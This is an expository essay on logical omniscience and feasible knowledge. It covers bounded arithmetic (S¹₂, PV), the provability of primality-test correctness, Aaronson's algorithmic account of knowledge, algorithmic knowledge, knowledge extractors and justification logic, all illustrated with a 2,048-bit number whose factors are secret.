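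The binary-search argument fails for NP properties because testing the midpoint could require a long search for y. Buss therefore treated ordinary induction for NP properties as a separate principle. It gives the theory T¹₂, which contains S¹₂ and may well be stronger.

Let A(x, y) be an NP property of pairs of numbers. By Buss's witnessing theorem, if S¹₂ proves that for every x there is a y such that A(x, y), then some polynomial-time algorithm finds such a y for any x. This y is called a witness because it makes the existence claim true. S¹₂ uses classical logic, so the algorithm exists even if the proof argues by contradiction and never describes one.

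Oliveira explains how to get the method in two stages. First, Buss's work shows that any statement of this form provable in S¹₂ is also provable in PV₁, a version of PV with quantifiers. Second, Herbrand's theorem applies to PV₁ because all its axioms can be written as "for all x, ...", with no claims of existence. The theorem turns a proof that every x has a y into a finite list of functions, at least one of which gives a correct y for each x. In PV₁ these functions are all polynomial-time, so a reasoner can compute every candidate, check each one, and keep one that works.

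The converse holds as well. For every polynomial-time function, S¹₂ has a definition and a proof that the function always has exactly one value.

### A fast test whose correctness is hard to prove

The 2004 primality test of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena is always right, so every number above 1 that fails it has a divisor other than 1 and itself. If S¹₂ proved this, the witnessing theorem would give a polynomial-time method for finding such a divisor. Given N from the running example, which fails the test, the method would output one of its two secret prime factors.

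Jalali and Ježil (2025), in *Feasibility of Primality in Bounded Arithmetic*, make this argument for PV₁ and call the fast factoring algorithm it would yield "utmost unlikely". The argument also applies to S¹₂, which proves no more statements of this form than PV₁. So unless factoring is easy, polynomial-time reasoning cannot establish that this polynomial-time test is correct.

The standard proof of correctness refers to a list of terms too long for S¹₂ to describe. For several values of a, the test checks whether (X + a)ⁿ and Xⁿ + a leave the same remainders when divided by n and by a certain short polynomial. If n is prime they do, because every coefficient in the expansion of (X + a)ⁿ except the first and last is a multiple of n. The test never writes out this expansion, since repeated squaring keeps all the intermediate results short. But the proof refers to all n + 1 terms, and for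 a 2,048-digit n there are more than 2²⁰⁴⁷ of them.

Jalali and Ježil therefore looked for a stronger theory. Adding the fact about (X + a)ⁿ to S¹₂ as an axiom is enough to prove that primes pass the test, but not that only primes pass. The proof of the second claim shows that if a composite number passed, two estimates of the size of a certain collection of polynomials would contradict each other. This requires a limit on how many roots a polynomial can have and a form of the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole.

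A theory called T₂ᶜᵒᵘⁿᵗ proves both directions. Like the theory T₂, it allows ordinary induction for all bounded formulas, but it also has functions that count how many numbers below a limit satisfy a formula.

| Theory | Induction | What it proves about the 2004 primality test |
|---|---|---|
| PV₁ | for quickly checkable properties | a proof that primes pass would make factoring easy |
| S¹₂ | on notation, for NP properties | the same |
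| S¹₂ with the axiom about (X + a)ⁿ | as for S¹₂ | primes pass |
| T₂ | ordinary, for all bounded formulas | a proof of correctness seems unlikely |
| T₂ᶜᵒᵘⁿᵗ | as for T₂, with counting | the test is correct |

S¹₂ can still prove that every number above 1 is a product of primes. Consider the lists of numbers above 1 whose product is x. None has more than |x| entries, and induction for NP properties lets one choose a longest list. Its entries are all prime, since splitting a composite entry would give a longer list. The witnessing theorem does not turn this proof into a factoring method, because "y is prime" means that no smaller number above 1 divides y, which is not in the form the theorem requires. Jalali and Ježil remark that the proof seems to need S¹₂, not just PV₁.

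Someone who reasons in S¹₂ can therefore prove that N has a prime factorisation and still have no way to find it.

### What feasible mathematics includes

Li asks what a mathematician would accept who was "skeptical of anything that cannot be constructed in polynomial time". His answer assumes that all objects are finite and consists of three informal postulates:

1. One may define a function if its construction clearly demonstrates that it is feasible.
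2. The facts that make up this construction count as axioms about the function.
3. One may use induction on binary notation to prove equations between such functions.

The words "clearly demonstrates" exclude some functions that may be fast. For example, one can find a prime with about n binary digits by starting at 2ⁿ and testing each number in turn. If Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between primes is true, this never takes long. But the conjecture was unproved when Li wrote, and even a true conjecture might have no feasible proof. Until a feasible proof is found, a feasible mathematician may not use the function.

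According to Li's Feasible Mathematics Thesis, a statement is provable under these postulates exactly when a straightforward formal version of it is provable in PV. Like the Church–Turing thesis, which identifies computation with what Turing machines can do, it relates an informal idea to a precise one, so nobody can prove it. An equation that is plainly provable by feasible means but has no straightforward proof in PV would refute it. Li supports the thesis mostly by showing, step by step, how to recover lists, loops and ordinary arithmetic from Cook's sparse rules.

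No feasible proof can show that 2ˣ exists for every x, because 2ˣ is too long to write down in time polynomial in the length of x. One version of the pigeonhole principle probably has no feasible proof either. In this version, any function from strings of n bits to strings of n − 1 bits sends two different inputs to the same output. This is true because there are twice as many inputs as outputs. But a feasible proof would yield a fast method for finding two such inputs, and cryptographers rely on hash functions for which they believe no such method exists.

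Ján Pich showed that PV can prove the PCP theorem, a much harder result. The theorem says that anyone can rewrite a proof so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will probably notice an error. In *Meta-Mathematics of Algebraic Complexity*, Garlík, Gryaznov and colleagues (2026) used a theory meant for still simpler computations to prove some recent results about the limits of arithmetic circuits.

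Li's example is Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes in a network. In his version every link has length 1, and the algorithm labels each point u with a distance d(u) from the start. The textbook proof shows by induction that after each round the labels are the lengths of the shortest routes through the points already dealt with. This induction is not feasible, because checking the claim directly would mean comparing each label with exponentially many routes. The obvious shortcut is to run Dijkstra's algorithm, but that assumes the algorithm is correct, which is what the proof is supposed to show.

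Li instead uses a condition that we can check link by link: if u has a finite label and v is its neighbour, then d(v) is at most d(u) + 1. Induction on the rounds shows that this holds when the algorithm stops. Along any route from the start, the first label is 0 and each link raises the label by at most 1, so the label after i links is at most i. Hence no route to a point has fewer links than the point's label. A feasible proof of a familiar fact can thus require a new idea, even when it is no longer than the old proof.

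### Feasibilism as an answer to Dummett

In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo use S¹₂ to answer Dummett's worry that his argument for intuitionism leads to strict finitism. They reply that the conclusion depends on what it means to be "capable" of carrying out a construction. The argument leads to strict finitism if "capable" refers to what a computer with fixed resources can do, and to intuitionism if the computer's resources are unlimited. They propose feasibilism, the view that a construction is legitimate when it can be carried out in polynomial time.

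Gorbow and Linnebo argue mainly from learning. Dummett's argument starts from how people learn mathematical terms, and they add that the training needed depends on the term's complexity. What people can do "in practice" should therefore increase with the task. Since feasibilism sets no upper limit on the numbers, adding 1 to a number always gives another number, and Wang's paradox does not arise.

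Polynomial time is a better limit than a fixed number of steps, but the appeal to learning does not single it out. The strict finitist's objection that nobody has learned anything from 10¹⁰⁰ steps still holds when that number is a modest power of the input length. Gorbow and Linnebo answer that a fixed limit would reflect the limits of a particular creature, whereas science looks for general principles. That gives theorists a good reason to prefer polynomial time, but it does not show that learners acquire the idea. Gorbow and Linnebo say they are sceptical of Dummett's argument in any case.

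S¹₂ has been called "Feasible Arithmetic", and Buss's results have been used to explain what its statements mean. A realizer of an NP statement is a construction that verifies it and can be recognised in polynomial time. For example, a realizer of "N has a proper divisor" is a divisor together with a record of the check. If S¹₂ proves that one NP statement implies another, a polynomial-time method turns any realizer of the first into a realizer of the second.

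Their draft of January 2026 makes one claim that is too strong, that for every NP statement, a single polynomial-time function supplies a realizer whenever the statement is true. For "x has a proper divisor", this would make factoring possible in polynomial time, and in general it would imply that P equals NP. Buss's theorem gives such a function only when S¹₂ proves that the statement holds for every input.

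Another problem arises if the stranger runs the Fermat test on N and gets a remainder other than 1. Nearly everyone would say that the stranger now knows that N is not prime. But under this account of meaning, "N is not prime" means "some number between 1 and N divides N", and only a divisor realizes it. The stranger has no divisor, and a proof in S¹₂ can't provide one unless there is a fast method that turns a failed Fermat test into a divisor. So feasibilism seems unable to count the stranger as knowing something that the test was designed to show.

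The logician Giorgi Japaridze avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of existence claim. In *Do not throw out the baby*, Japaridze (2026) argues that weak theories of arithmetic discard useful truths along with infeasible computations. He keeps all the axioms of Peano arithmetic and adds a second "there is", which requires a machine to produce the object. In his system CLA4, every theorem describes a task with a polynomial-time solution, and one can extract the solution from the proof.

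CLA4 proves that a machine can decide, for every x, whether x has proper divisors, without having to produce them. No proof in CLA4 is known that a machine can produce them whenever they exist, and such a proof would again imply that factoring is easy. This fits the stranger, who knows that N has divisors but cannot produce them. But CLA4 contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, so as an account of what somebody knows, it would be even further from what a limited reasoner can achieve.

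### Limits on concepts and limits on search

Suppose a limited reasoner ought to believe exactly the theorems of S¹₂. This standard has several advantages. Unlike Sazonov's system, it allows anyone who has proved A and "A implies B" to conclude B. An outsider can check a written proof line by line in polynomial time. The standard also does not depend much on the choice of symbols. Gorbow and Linnebo point to a weak set theory by Tabatabai and Thapen that looks different but yields the same functions on binary strings.

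But the theorems of S¹₂ are deductively closed, so logical omniscience returns for a reasoner who believes all of them. If p is one of the secret prime factors of N, written out as a numeral, then S¹₂ has a short proof that p divides N, which is the division itself. The reasoner would therefore know the factors. The reasoner would also know whether White can force a win in chess, because the standard game is finite and S¹₂ either proves or refutes the claim, through a calculation that nobody could complete.

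Li accepts this consequence. In his view, a proof of length 10¹⁰⁰ can be feasible if it obeys the three postulates, while a one-line proof is infeasible if it defines an infeasible function. He cites Pich's remark that ultrafinitists reject PV proofs for this reason.

The reasoner also has no general way to tell what the standard requires. S¹₂ contains enough arithmetic for the classic undecidability results to apply, so no algorithm determines whether an arbitrary statement is one of its theorems. Limiting the length of proofs would make the question decidable, but it would then be the question in Gödel's letter, for which nobody knows a fast method.

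S¹₂ thus limits the concepts that may appear in a proof, but not the search for one. Given a proof that every x has a y, the witnessing theorem guarantees a fast method for finding y from x, but it does not limit how long finding that proof may take. The theorem also does not apply to isolated facts such as the factorisation of N.

### What a general proof is worth in a single case

A result in Cook's 1975 paper greatly helps a reasoner who already has a proof in PV. For example, PV proves the equation x × y = y × x. For numbers of 2,048 binary digits, this equation becomes a formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The formula has 4,096 variables for the digits of x and y, and more for the intermediate results of the multiplications. Checking every case would mean going through 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ combinations of digits.

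Cook showed that no such check is needed. If PV proves an equation, the propositional formula for each input length n has a proof whose size is polynomial in n, and a polynomial-time algorithm constructs that proof. The proofs are in Extended Frege, which is textbook propositional logic plus a rule that lets a new variable stand for a longer formula. The rule is included to handle induction, where each step refers to the result of the previous one. Without abbreviations, the formulas could grow exponentially, much as the nested definitions did for Parikh's feasible numbers.

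Someone who has the general proof can therefore produce the proof for any given length without searching for it. This partly answers the objection from proof search. A reasoner cannot reasonably be expected to believe every theorem of PV, but it may be reasonable to expect it to apply the proofs it already has.

Polynomial-size proofs can still be too large, so it matters how large they get. *On the Time Complexity of Feasible Proofs* (Li, 2025) defines the time complexity of a PV proof as the size of the Extended Frege proof that a fixed version of Cook's translation produces from it. This size depends on the length of the inputs and resembles a program's running time, whereas the length of the PV proof resembles the length of the program's code.

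For each k, Li finds two PV proofs with lengths proportional to k but very different time complexities. One complexity grows in proportion to n, and the other grows at least as fast as n raised to the power 2ᵏ. For k = 3 and n = 2,048, ignoring constant factors, the first is a few thousand symbols and the second is about 3 × 10²⁶. A reasoner could therefore have a proof of a few lines but be unable to apply it to numbers as long as N.

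Cryptographers already have to consider both the length of a PV proof and its time complexity. Li describes work by Jain and Jin on obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works. Their method uses a PV proof that two programs always give the same output. The size of the scrambled program grows with the proof's length, and its running time grows with the proof's time complexity.

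Li's main theorem shows that no fixed power bounds the time complexity needed to prove every provable equation, however long or clever the proofs. Even stating an equation can have high time complexity, as with M(x) = M(x) where M is a slow program, so he measures each proof's time complexity relative to that of stating its conclusion. There is a constant c such that, for every exponent d, some equation has a proof whose time complexity is roughly that of stating the equation raised to the power cd, but has no proof of any length that stays within the power d. These equations come from a time-limited version of Gödel's incompleteness argument, and each means, roughly, that it has no proof within a certain time.

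No single exponent therefore covers everything that polynomial-time reasoning can prove. Anyone who uses PV as a standard for a particular reasoner must also choose a resource limit, and some of PV's theorems will exceed it.

Time complexity suits this purpose fairly well, although it depends on the chosen translation, which may not give the shortest proofs. Li provides an algorithm that calculates the time complexity from the PV proof and the input length without writing out the propositional proof. For a short PV proof, the algorithm takes very little time even when n is large, so a reasoner could estimate how much computation the proof would require for 2,048-digit numbers before deciding whether to apply it.

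## Knowledge as possession of a fast method

Much of what people call knowledge is an ability to answer questions. Someone who knows Spanish can understand sentences they have never heard, and someone who knows the rules of bridge can tell whether a given play is legal. Aaronson proposes that such knowledge consists of having an internal algorithm that answers a large, perhaps unlimited, family of questions in a reasonable time. This account describes a reasoner by the methods it has, whereas PV and S¹₂ describe it by the theorems it can prove.

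### Stalnaker's puzzle

Many people can confirm in their heads that 43 × 37 = 1591, because (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9. Far fewer can quickly name the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. Suppose we define knowledge as whatever an agent can retrieve within a certain amount of effort, and set the limit so that an agent can confirm the product but not name the factors. Robert Stalnaker asked whether this agent knows the prime factors of 1591. This definition doesn't settle the question, because the effort depends on which question is asked, and what an agent knows shouldn't depend on being asked.

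Stalnaker's own approach, which Elga and Rayo developed further, divides an agent's beliefs into fragments. As *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* explains, the agent then has access to different information under different conditions. This describes the case of 1591 well, but it doesn't explain why confirming is easier than naming. Wolfgang Schwarz agrees that a realistic model should not make all information instantly accessible. Ideally, he would also like it to avoid assumptions about how the agent stores information, but he thinks it is not obvious that anyone can build such a model.

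Aaronson explains the puzzle by treating each question as an instance of a general problem. Confirming that 43 × 37 = 1591 is an instance of multiplication, for which schoolchildren learn a fast method, while naming the factors of 1591 is an instance of factoring, for which nobody has published one. A person can have a fast method for multiplication without having one for factoring, so it is not contradictory that they can confirm the product but not name the factors.

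Families also explain how people can know things they have never considered. Most people have never thought about 83,190, but they can tell at once that it is composite. A four-year-old won't expect a stack of books to get taller when someone rearranges it. In effect, the child has an algorithm that outputs "true" for any statement of the form x + y = y + x without looking at the numbers. But the child has no method for sentences that begin "for all real numbers x and y", so does not yet know the general law that addition is commutative.

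### Known primes

Mathematicians seem to rely on a similar idea when they speak of known primes. When Aaronson wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has nearly 13 million decimal digits. Knowing it can't require having read them all. But it must take more than an expression that picks out exactly one number and a proof that this number is prime, because otherwise anyone could break the record with the expression "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1". A program could even find that prime, and we can bound the number of steps in advance because there is always a prime between a number and its double.

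Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in the algorithms. For any k, a known algorithm writes out 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to its number of digits. No known algorithm provably finds the first prime after 2ᵏ − 1 at a similar speed. A proof of Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between primes would provide one, and would make "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" the name of a known prime. The Riemann hypothesis gives only a much weaker limit on the gaps, about n × 2^(n/2) for primes with n digits.

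The same criterion applies to N, the 2,048-bit number in the running example. The stranger can write down "the smaller prime factor of N", which picks out exactly one prime. Writing this expression does not count as knowing the prime, because no known fast algorithm turns expressions of this form into digits.

### Why closure does not lead to omniscience

Closing a set of known sentences under logic leads to omniscience. Closing a set of methods under rules for combining them might seem to produce a reasoner who can compute anything, since someone who can compute f and g efficiently can also compute f(x) + g(x) and f(g(x)) efficiently.

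Running one polynomial-time method on the output of another still takes polynomial time. Suppose that on an input of length n, g takes n² steps and f takes n³. The output of g has at most about n² digits, so applying f to it takes at most about (n²)³ = n⁶ steps, which is slower than either method alone but still polynomial. Cobham's axioms generate exactly the polynomial-time functions, using only rules that preserve such a limit on running time. An agent who can compute only these functions can't play perfect chess on an n × n board for every n, because mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method does this.

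Aaronson also gives a counting argument. The true sentences of a language form an infinite list, and a closure could in principle contain them all. But there are too many functions on the whole numbers to list, so any closure built from a few functions and rules misses almost all of them. The argument is correct but explains little about limited reasoners, since almost all of the missing functions cannot be computed at any speed. The chess example is more informative, because an unlimited machine could play perfectly on boards of every size.

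### Learning an algorithm and choosing a family

An agent who can already compute every polynomial-time function seems to have no new algorithms to learn. On this account, people had the ability to carry out the 2004 primality test long before anyone discovered it. Aaronson replies that an agent can have a latent ability without knowing it. The agent may not know a suitable algorithm, or may know one without realising what it computes. He accepts that a full theory would also have to explain knowledge of algorithms without bringing back omniscience. But he thinks the account already makes progress, since a person may be unable to factor large numbers simply because no fast method exists.

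This reply explains ignorance only where no fast method exists, and nobody has proved that none exists for factoring. If one does, the stranger has the latent ability to factor N, and only the missing theory could explain why the stranger does not know the factors. Recognising what an algorithm computes can also take more mathematics than running it. For instance, the theory PV₁ cannot prove the 2004 test correct unless factoring is easy.

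The problem is worse for a single number. Cobham's axioms count every constant function as efficiently computable, including the one that always outputs p, the smaller prime factor of N. The stranger therefore has the latent ability to output p, and lacks only the knowledge that this particular constant function gives a factor of N.

Judging an agent by families of questions instead of single ones raises another difficulty, because every question belongs to many families. Aaronson's example is "Is 432,150 composite?" The question is an instance of both "Is this large number composite?", which people find very hard, and "Is this large number that ends in 0 composite?", which is trivial. He answers that the agent must know a fast algorithm for some family that contains the question, and must also recognise that the question belongs to that family. Someone who notices the final 0 therefore knows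 that 432,150 is composite.

In Stalnaker's example, anyone who notices that 1591 = 40² − 3² can factor it immediately. The same method would work on N if its two primes agreed in the first half of their digits. The stranger could round the square root of N up to a whole number, square it, subtract N, and find that the result was itself a square. Primes chosen at random almost never agree so closely, but a hard family can still contain easy members. This makes Aaronson's answer partly circular, because he wanted to explain knowledge of particular facts about a number in terms of methods, and recognising that N belongs to an easy family already requires such knowledge.

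Aaronson says that complexity theory has "not yet come close" to solving logical omniscience, and he does not know whether a satisfying account of knowledge is possible. He claims a solution only for a limiting case where questions grow without bound, so it does not cover chess on an ordinary board. He compares this to physics, where researchers may understand gravitational entropy only in extreme cases, such as black holes, and start from there.

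### Algorithmic knowledge

A formal model of knowledge can avoid the problem of latent ability by including the agent's algorithm in the description of the agent. Halpern, Moses and Vardi (1994), in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, describe an agent's state at a given moment as a pair (A, ℓ). Here ℓ is the agent's data, such as the messages it has received, and A is the algorithm it currently uses. Given a sentence φ and the data, A outputs "yes", "no" or "?". The agent knows φ exactly when

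A(φ, ℓ) = "yes".

The output "no" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. The output "?" means that A cannot determine whether the agent knows φ.

Requiring only that a correct algorithm exist would not be enough. Suppose one program always outputs "yes" and another always outputs "no". For any yes-or-no question, one of them is right, and the agent could run either. But the agent doesn't have the answer unless it knows which program to use. The constant function that outputs p is useless to the stranger for the same reason.

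In this model, learning an algorithm is a change in A. The model also separates knowing how from knowing that. Two blackjack players may see the same cards, but a card counter has more data because she remembers earlier rounds. She also has a better algorithm for deciding whether to draw. The division is not always clear, since a decryption key, for example, could count as data or as part of the decryption algorithm.

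The definition allows even trivial algorithms. Halpern and Pucella show that, for any finite list of sentences, an algorithm that checks whether φ is on the list gives an agent knowledge of exactly those sentences. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* therefore considers agents whose algorithms derive sentences from their observations by fixed rules. It calls such knowledge "feasible" when the algorithm is efficient, for instance if it runs in polynomial time.

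Yoram Moses had already proposed a definition with a built-in limit in *Resource-Bounded Knowledge* (1988), which Halpern and colleagues call a precursor of their own model. Roughly, a processor knows a fact if a test within its resource limits can establish the fact from its local state. If the limit is polynomial time, the stranger knows that N is composite, because the Fermat test shows this. The stranger does not know whether N has a divisor between 2 and some bound y, except when y is very small or very large, because no known polynomial-time test can decide this. Such a definition must also require the processor to have the test, since there is always a program with p built into it that would decide the question very quickly.

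Algorithmic knowledge gives the same results for these sentences, but it gives a problematic result for "p divides N", with all the digits of p written out. The stranger's algorithm can do the division and output "yes", so by the definition the stranger knows that p divides N, despite never having seen p. This is Stalnaker's puzzle again, because the definition depends on how the agent would answer a question that nobody has asked.

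Halpern and colleagues' encryption example raises the same problem. They say that someone with the secret key explicitly knows what an encrypted message contains, while an eavesdropper knows it only implicitly. But if the encryption function is public and always encrypts a given text the same way, the eavesdropper can check a proposed text by encrypting it and comparing the result with the encrypted message. The key therefore gives its holder an advantage in producing the text, but none in confirming it.

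### Knowledge and lucky guesses

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definition describes belief, because an algorithm that outputs "yes" may be wrong. To define knowledge, they also require the algorithm to be sound. An algorithm is sound if the agent knows φ in Hintikka's possible-worlds sense whenever it outputs "yes" and does not know φ in that sense whenever it outputs "no".

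Soundness must hold in every situation that could arise, and this is meant to exclude luck. A program that labels every number composite is correct for N but unsound, because it would give primes the same label. An algorithm that always outputs "?" is sound but useless, so an agent's expertise depends on how rarely its algorithm outputs "?".

For mathematical statements, soundness does not always exclude luck. Suppose a programmer guesses that the smaller factor of N ends in 7, and writes a program that answers "yes" to that sentence and "?" to every other. If the guess is right, the sentence is true in every world, so the program is sound. Soundness rules out the guess only if the sentence is about "the number received", which could have been some other number. An answer about N should therefore count as knowledge only if the method that produced it also gives right answers about other numbers.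 This again requires choosing a family of numbers.

Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, found a related difficulty with algorithms that make random choices. In their example, Alice tests a number n with Michael Rabin's primality test, which picks a random number a below n and makes a quick check. A prime n always passes. At least half of the possible choices of a reveal when n is composite, but a composite n can still pass by chance, so the test is not sound.

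Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm (α, β)-reliable for φ if it outputs "yes" with probability at least α when φ is true, and at most β when φ is false. One round of Rabin's test is (1, ½)-reliable for "n is prime". They measure the weight of evidence that a "yes" gives for φ on a scale from 0 to 1, and prove that it is at least α/(α + β), which is ⅔ for one round of Rabin's test.

The difficulty is that once Alice sees n, the standard model implies that she knows whether it is prime before she runs the test, because the answer is the same in every possible world consistent with her information. Halpern and Pucella represent her uncertainty by adding impossible worlds, in which the usual laws of arithmetic fail.

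The probability that n is prime depends on both the weight of evidence from the test and how likely n was to be prime before the test. About 1 in 710 numbers with 1,024 binary digits is prime. The results below are for a number of that length that is picked at random and passes several independent rounds.

| Rounds passed | Highest chance that a composite number passes | Lowest weight of evidence for "prime" | Lowest probability that the number is prime |
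|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.667 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.999 | 59% |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 0.999999 | 99.9% |

A number that passes ten rounds could still have a 41% chance of being composite, even though the evidence that it is prime looks overwhelming. An engineer who stopped there could hardly claim to know that it was prime. But if the number fails even one round, it is certainly composite, because no prime fails. The stranger who runs Rabin's test on N can therefore come to know that N is composite, even though the test picks *a* at random.

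An answer found by luck can also count as knowledge if the algorithm checks it. Halpern and Pucella describe an eavesdropper who guesses r keys at random and tries them on messages encrypted with K of the M possible keys. They assume that the eavesdropper can recognise a successful decryption, which makes the algorithm sound. As long as K is less than half of M, the chance of success is below 1 − e^(−2rK/M). For a trillion guesses at a single 128-bit key, this limit is about 6 × 10⁻²⁷. By the same reasoning, a stranger who guessed p by extraordinary luck and then divided N by it would know the factors, because the division would prove the guess right.

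### Extracting a secret

Because an outsider often can't inspect a machine's algorithm, cryptographers define a machine's knowledge by what others could get out of it. A machine knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called a knowledge extractor, can recover the secret by running the machine on inputs that the procedure selects. The same extractor must work for a whole family of problems, because otherwise a program with p built into it would count as an extractor for N.

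For example, suppose that a machine can find square roots modulo N. Given the remainder that some square z² leaves on division by N, it returns a number w whose square leaves the same remainder. An extractor can use this machine to factor N:

1. Choose a random z below N and give the machine the remainder of z².
2. The machine returns some w. Nearly every such remainder has four square roots below N, and the machine has no way to tell which of them was z. So about half the time, w is neither z nor N − z.
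3. In that case, w − z is a multiple of exactly one of N's two primes. Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors quickly finds that prime.

If N is 1591, the extractor might choose 20 and give the machine its square, 400. The machine might return 797, since 797² = 635,209 also leaves a remainder of 400 when divided by 1591. The difference between 797 and 20 is 777, and the greatest common divisor of 777 and 1591 is 37.

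By this definition, the machine knows the factors of N, even if p appears nowhere in its memory and it has no instruction for printing p. The person who made N knows them too. An extractor would get nothing from the stranger that it couldn't compute itself, so the stranger does not know the factors unless factoring is easy. The definition avoids the problem with the sentence "p divides N" because the extractor has to produce p without being given it. It also deals with lucky guesses, since a machine that returned one correct root by chance would usually fail when the extractor ran it again.

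But the definition counts too much as knowledge. An extractor can carry out any feasible computation without help, so every machine counts as knowing whatever is easy to compute. Even a machine that does nothing counts as knowing that N is composite. This is harmless in cryptography, where the aim is to find out what one party has that another could not compute alone. As a general account of knowledge, however, the definition has the same problem with latent ability as Aaronson's. If a fast factoring method exists, even an undiscovered one, every machine already counts as knowing p and q.

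## Logics in which every claim to know must carry cheap evidence

Definitions based on extractors count a machine as knowing everything that some feasible computation could reveal, even by methods that nobody has discovered. One way to avoid this is to require the claim to know to include the evidence. The logicians Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets developed this idea into a test for logics of knowledge, which compares the length of the claim "the agent knows F" with the work needed to prove F. If a logic has short theorems of this form but nobody could feasibly prove the statements F, the agent it describes is logically omniscient. A long proof is acceptable if the claim to know is comparably long.

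### The weak test and the strong test

Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), consider any logic that has proofs a computer can check in polynomial time and some sentences that mean "F is known". Whenever such a knowledge claim is a theorem, F must be a theorem too. They propose two tests:

- Weak test: there is a polynomial P such that, whenever a knowledge claim of length n is a theorem, the statement F has a proof of at most P(n) symbols.
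- Strong test: a polynomial-time algorithm turns every such claim into a proof of F.

Any logic that passes the strong test also passes the weak one, because a polynomial-time algorithm cannot write a proof longer than a polynomial.

The difference matters for the number N from the running example. If y is smaller than both secret primes, then N has no divisor between 2 and y. Someone who knows the two primes can give a short proof of this fact by writing them down, checking that each is prime, and multiplying them. A logic could therefore pass the weak test and still count the stranger as knowing this fact, although the stranger has no feasible way to find the proof. Under the strong test, the knowledge claim would have to contain enough information to recover the proof, unless factoring is easy.

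### Why standard logics of knowledge fail

The argument uses the class coNP, the yes-or-no problems whose "no" answers can be checked in polynomial time, given a proof. The standard example is whether a propositional formula is a tautology. A single assignment of truth values that makes the formula false proves that it is not. Proving that it is a tautology seems harder, since a truth table for 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. Many tautologies have much shorter proofs, but nobody knows a proof system in which every tautology has a proof of polynomial length. Such a system exists exactly when NP = coNP, and most researchers believe the two classes differ.

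In the standard modal logics of knowledge, KF is a theorem exactly when F is. These logics contain propositional logic and prove no propositional formula that is not a tautology. The weak test then leads to NP = coNP as follows:

1. Let F be a tautology with n symbols. F is a theorem, so KF is a theorem too.
2. KF has n + 1 symbols.
3. If the logic passes the weak test, F has a proof of at most P(n + 1) symbols.
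4. A propositional formula that is not a tautology has no proof in the logic at all.
5. So the tautologies are exactly the propositional formulas with proofs of at most this length. Anyone who has such a proof can check it in polynomial time, so the tautology problem is in NP.
6. Every problem in coNP reduces to the tautology problem in polynomial time, so every problem in coNP is in NP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that every problem in NP is in coNP, so the classes are equal.

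If the logic passed the strong test, P would equal NP. To find out whether F is a tautology, one could write down KF, run the algorithm for its maximum time, and check whether the output is a proof of F. That would solve every problem in coNP in polynomial time and, with the yes and no answers swapped, every problem in NP.

The argument works for every proof system, so a better one would not help. Artemov and Kuznets also show that counting lines instead of symbols does not help for the usual proofs from axioms. In the logic they examine, weakening the rule that derives KA from any theorem A, so that it applies only to axioms, leaves the theorems unchanged but makes the proofs longer, so by their measure the problem gets worse. The problem arises because K adds one symbol to F whether F is "A or not A" or a tautology with no known short proof.

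### Putting the reasons into the claim

Justification logic replaces KF with t : F, which means "t is a justification for F". The justification term t is a symbolic record of how someone derived F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justification Logic* (2011) traces the idea to a lecture Gödel gave in Vienna in 1938. The lecture remained unpublished until 1995, and by then Artemov had rediscovered the idea and developed it as the Logic of Proofs.

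Terms consist of variables, which stand for unspecified justifications, and constants, which stand for justifications of axioms. Two operations combine them:

- Application: if s : (F → G) and t : F, then (s·t) : G. The arrow means "implies".
- Sum: if s : F or t : F, then (s + t) : F. The encyclopedia compares s and t to two volumes of a reference work. If one volume justifies F, so does the set.

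Some systems also have a "proof checker", written !. If t : F, then !t justifies the statement t : F itself.

For example, suppose the stranger runs the Fermat test on N. Let R be "the test leaves a remainder other than 1", C be "N is composite", and D be "N is odd". The last four lines below follow a derivation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some More Technical Matters*.

| Line | Statement | Source |
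|---|---|---|
| 1 | u : (R → C) | a proof of Fermat's little theorem |
| 2 | v : R | the record of the test |
| 3 | (u·v) : C | application to lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | c : (C → (D → (C and D))) | an axiom of propositional logic |
| 5 | (c·(u·v)) : (D → (C and D)) | application to lines 4 and 3 |
| 6 | w : D | the last digit of N |
| 7 | ((c·(u·v))·w) : (C and D) | application to lines 5 and 6 |

The final term records every step: the stranger applied the theorem to the test result, put the conclusion into the axiom, and then added the fact about the last digit. The claim K(C and D) contains none of this information.

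An agent can still draw all the usual inferences, but each one makes the evidence term longer. Artemov proved that every theorem of S4, a standard modal logic of knowledge, becomes a theorem of the Logic of Proofs when suitable terms replace the K's.

Justifications belong to sentences, not to the sets of worlds in which those sentences are true. A proof of 0 = 0 is not a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, although both statements are true in every world. Even a justification for P need not justify "P and P" until the agent has taken another step. Whether an agent counts as knowing something therefore depends on how it is worded, but the justification term records the steps needed to change the wording.

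### Why justification logics pass

An algorithm can check a claim t : F by working from the smallest parts of t up to the whole term. It first looks up which axioms each constant justifies. For a subterm r·s, it collects every H such that r justifies some G → H and s justifies G. For r + s, it combines the statements justified by r with those justified by s. Finally, it checks whether F is among the statements that t justifies.

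Checking such a claim is fast if the list of basic justifications is finite and pairs each constant with particular axioms. Applying a justification s to another never produces more statements than s already justifies, and each new statement is shorter than the implication it came from. Sum only combines two collections of statements. The total work is therefore polynomial in the length of the claim and the list.

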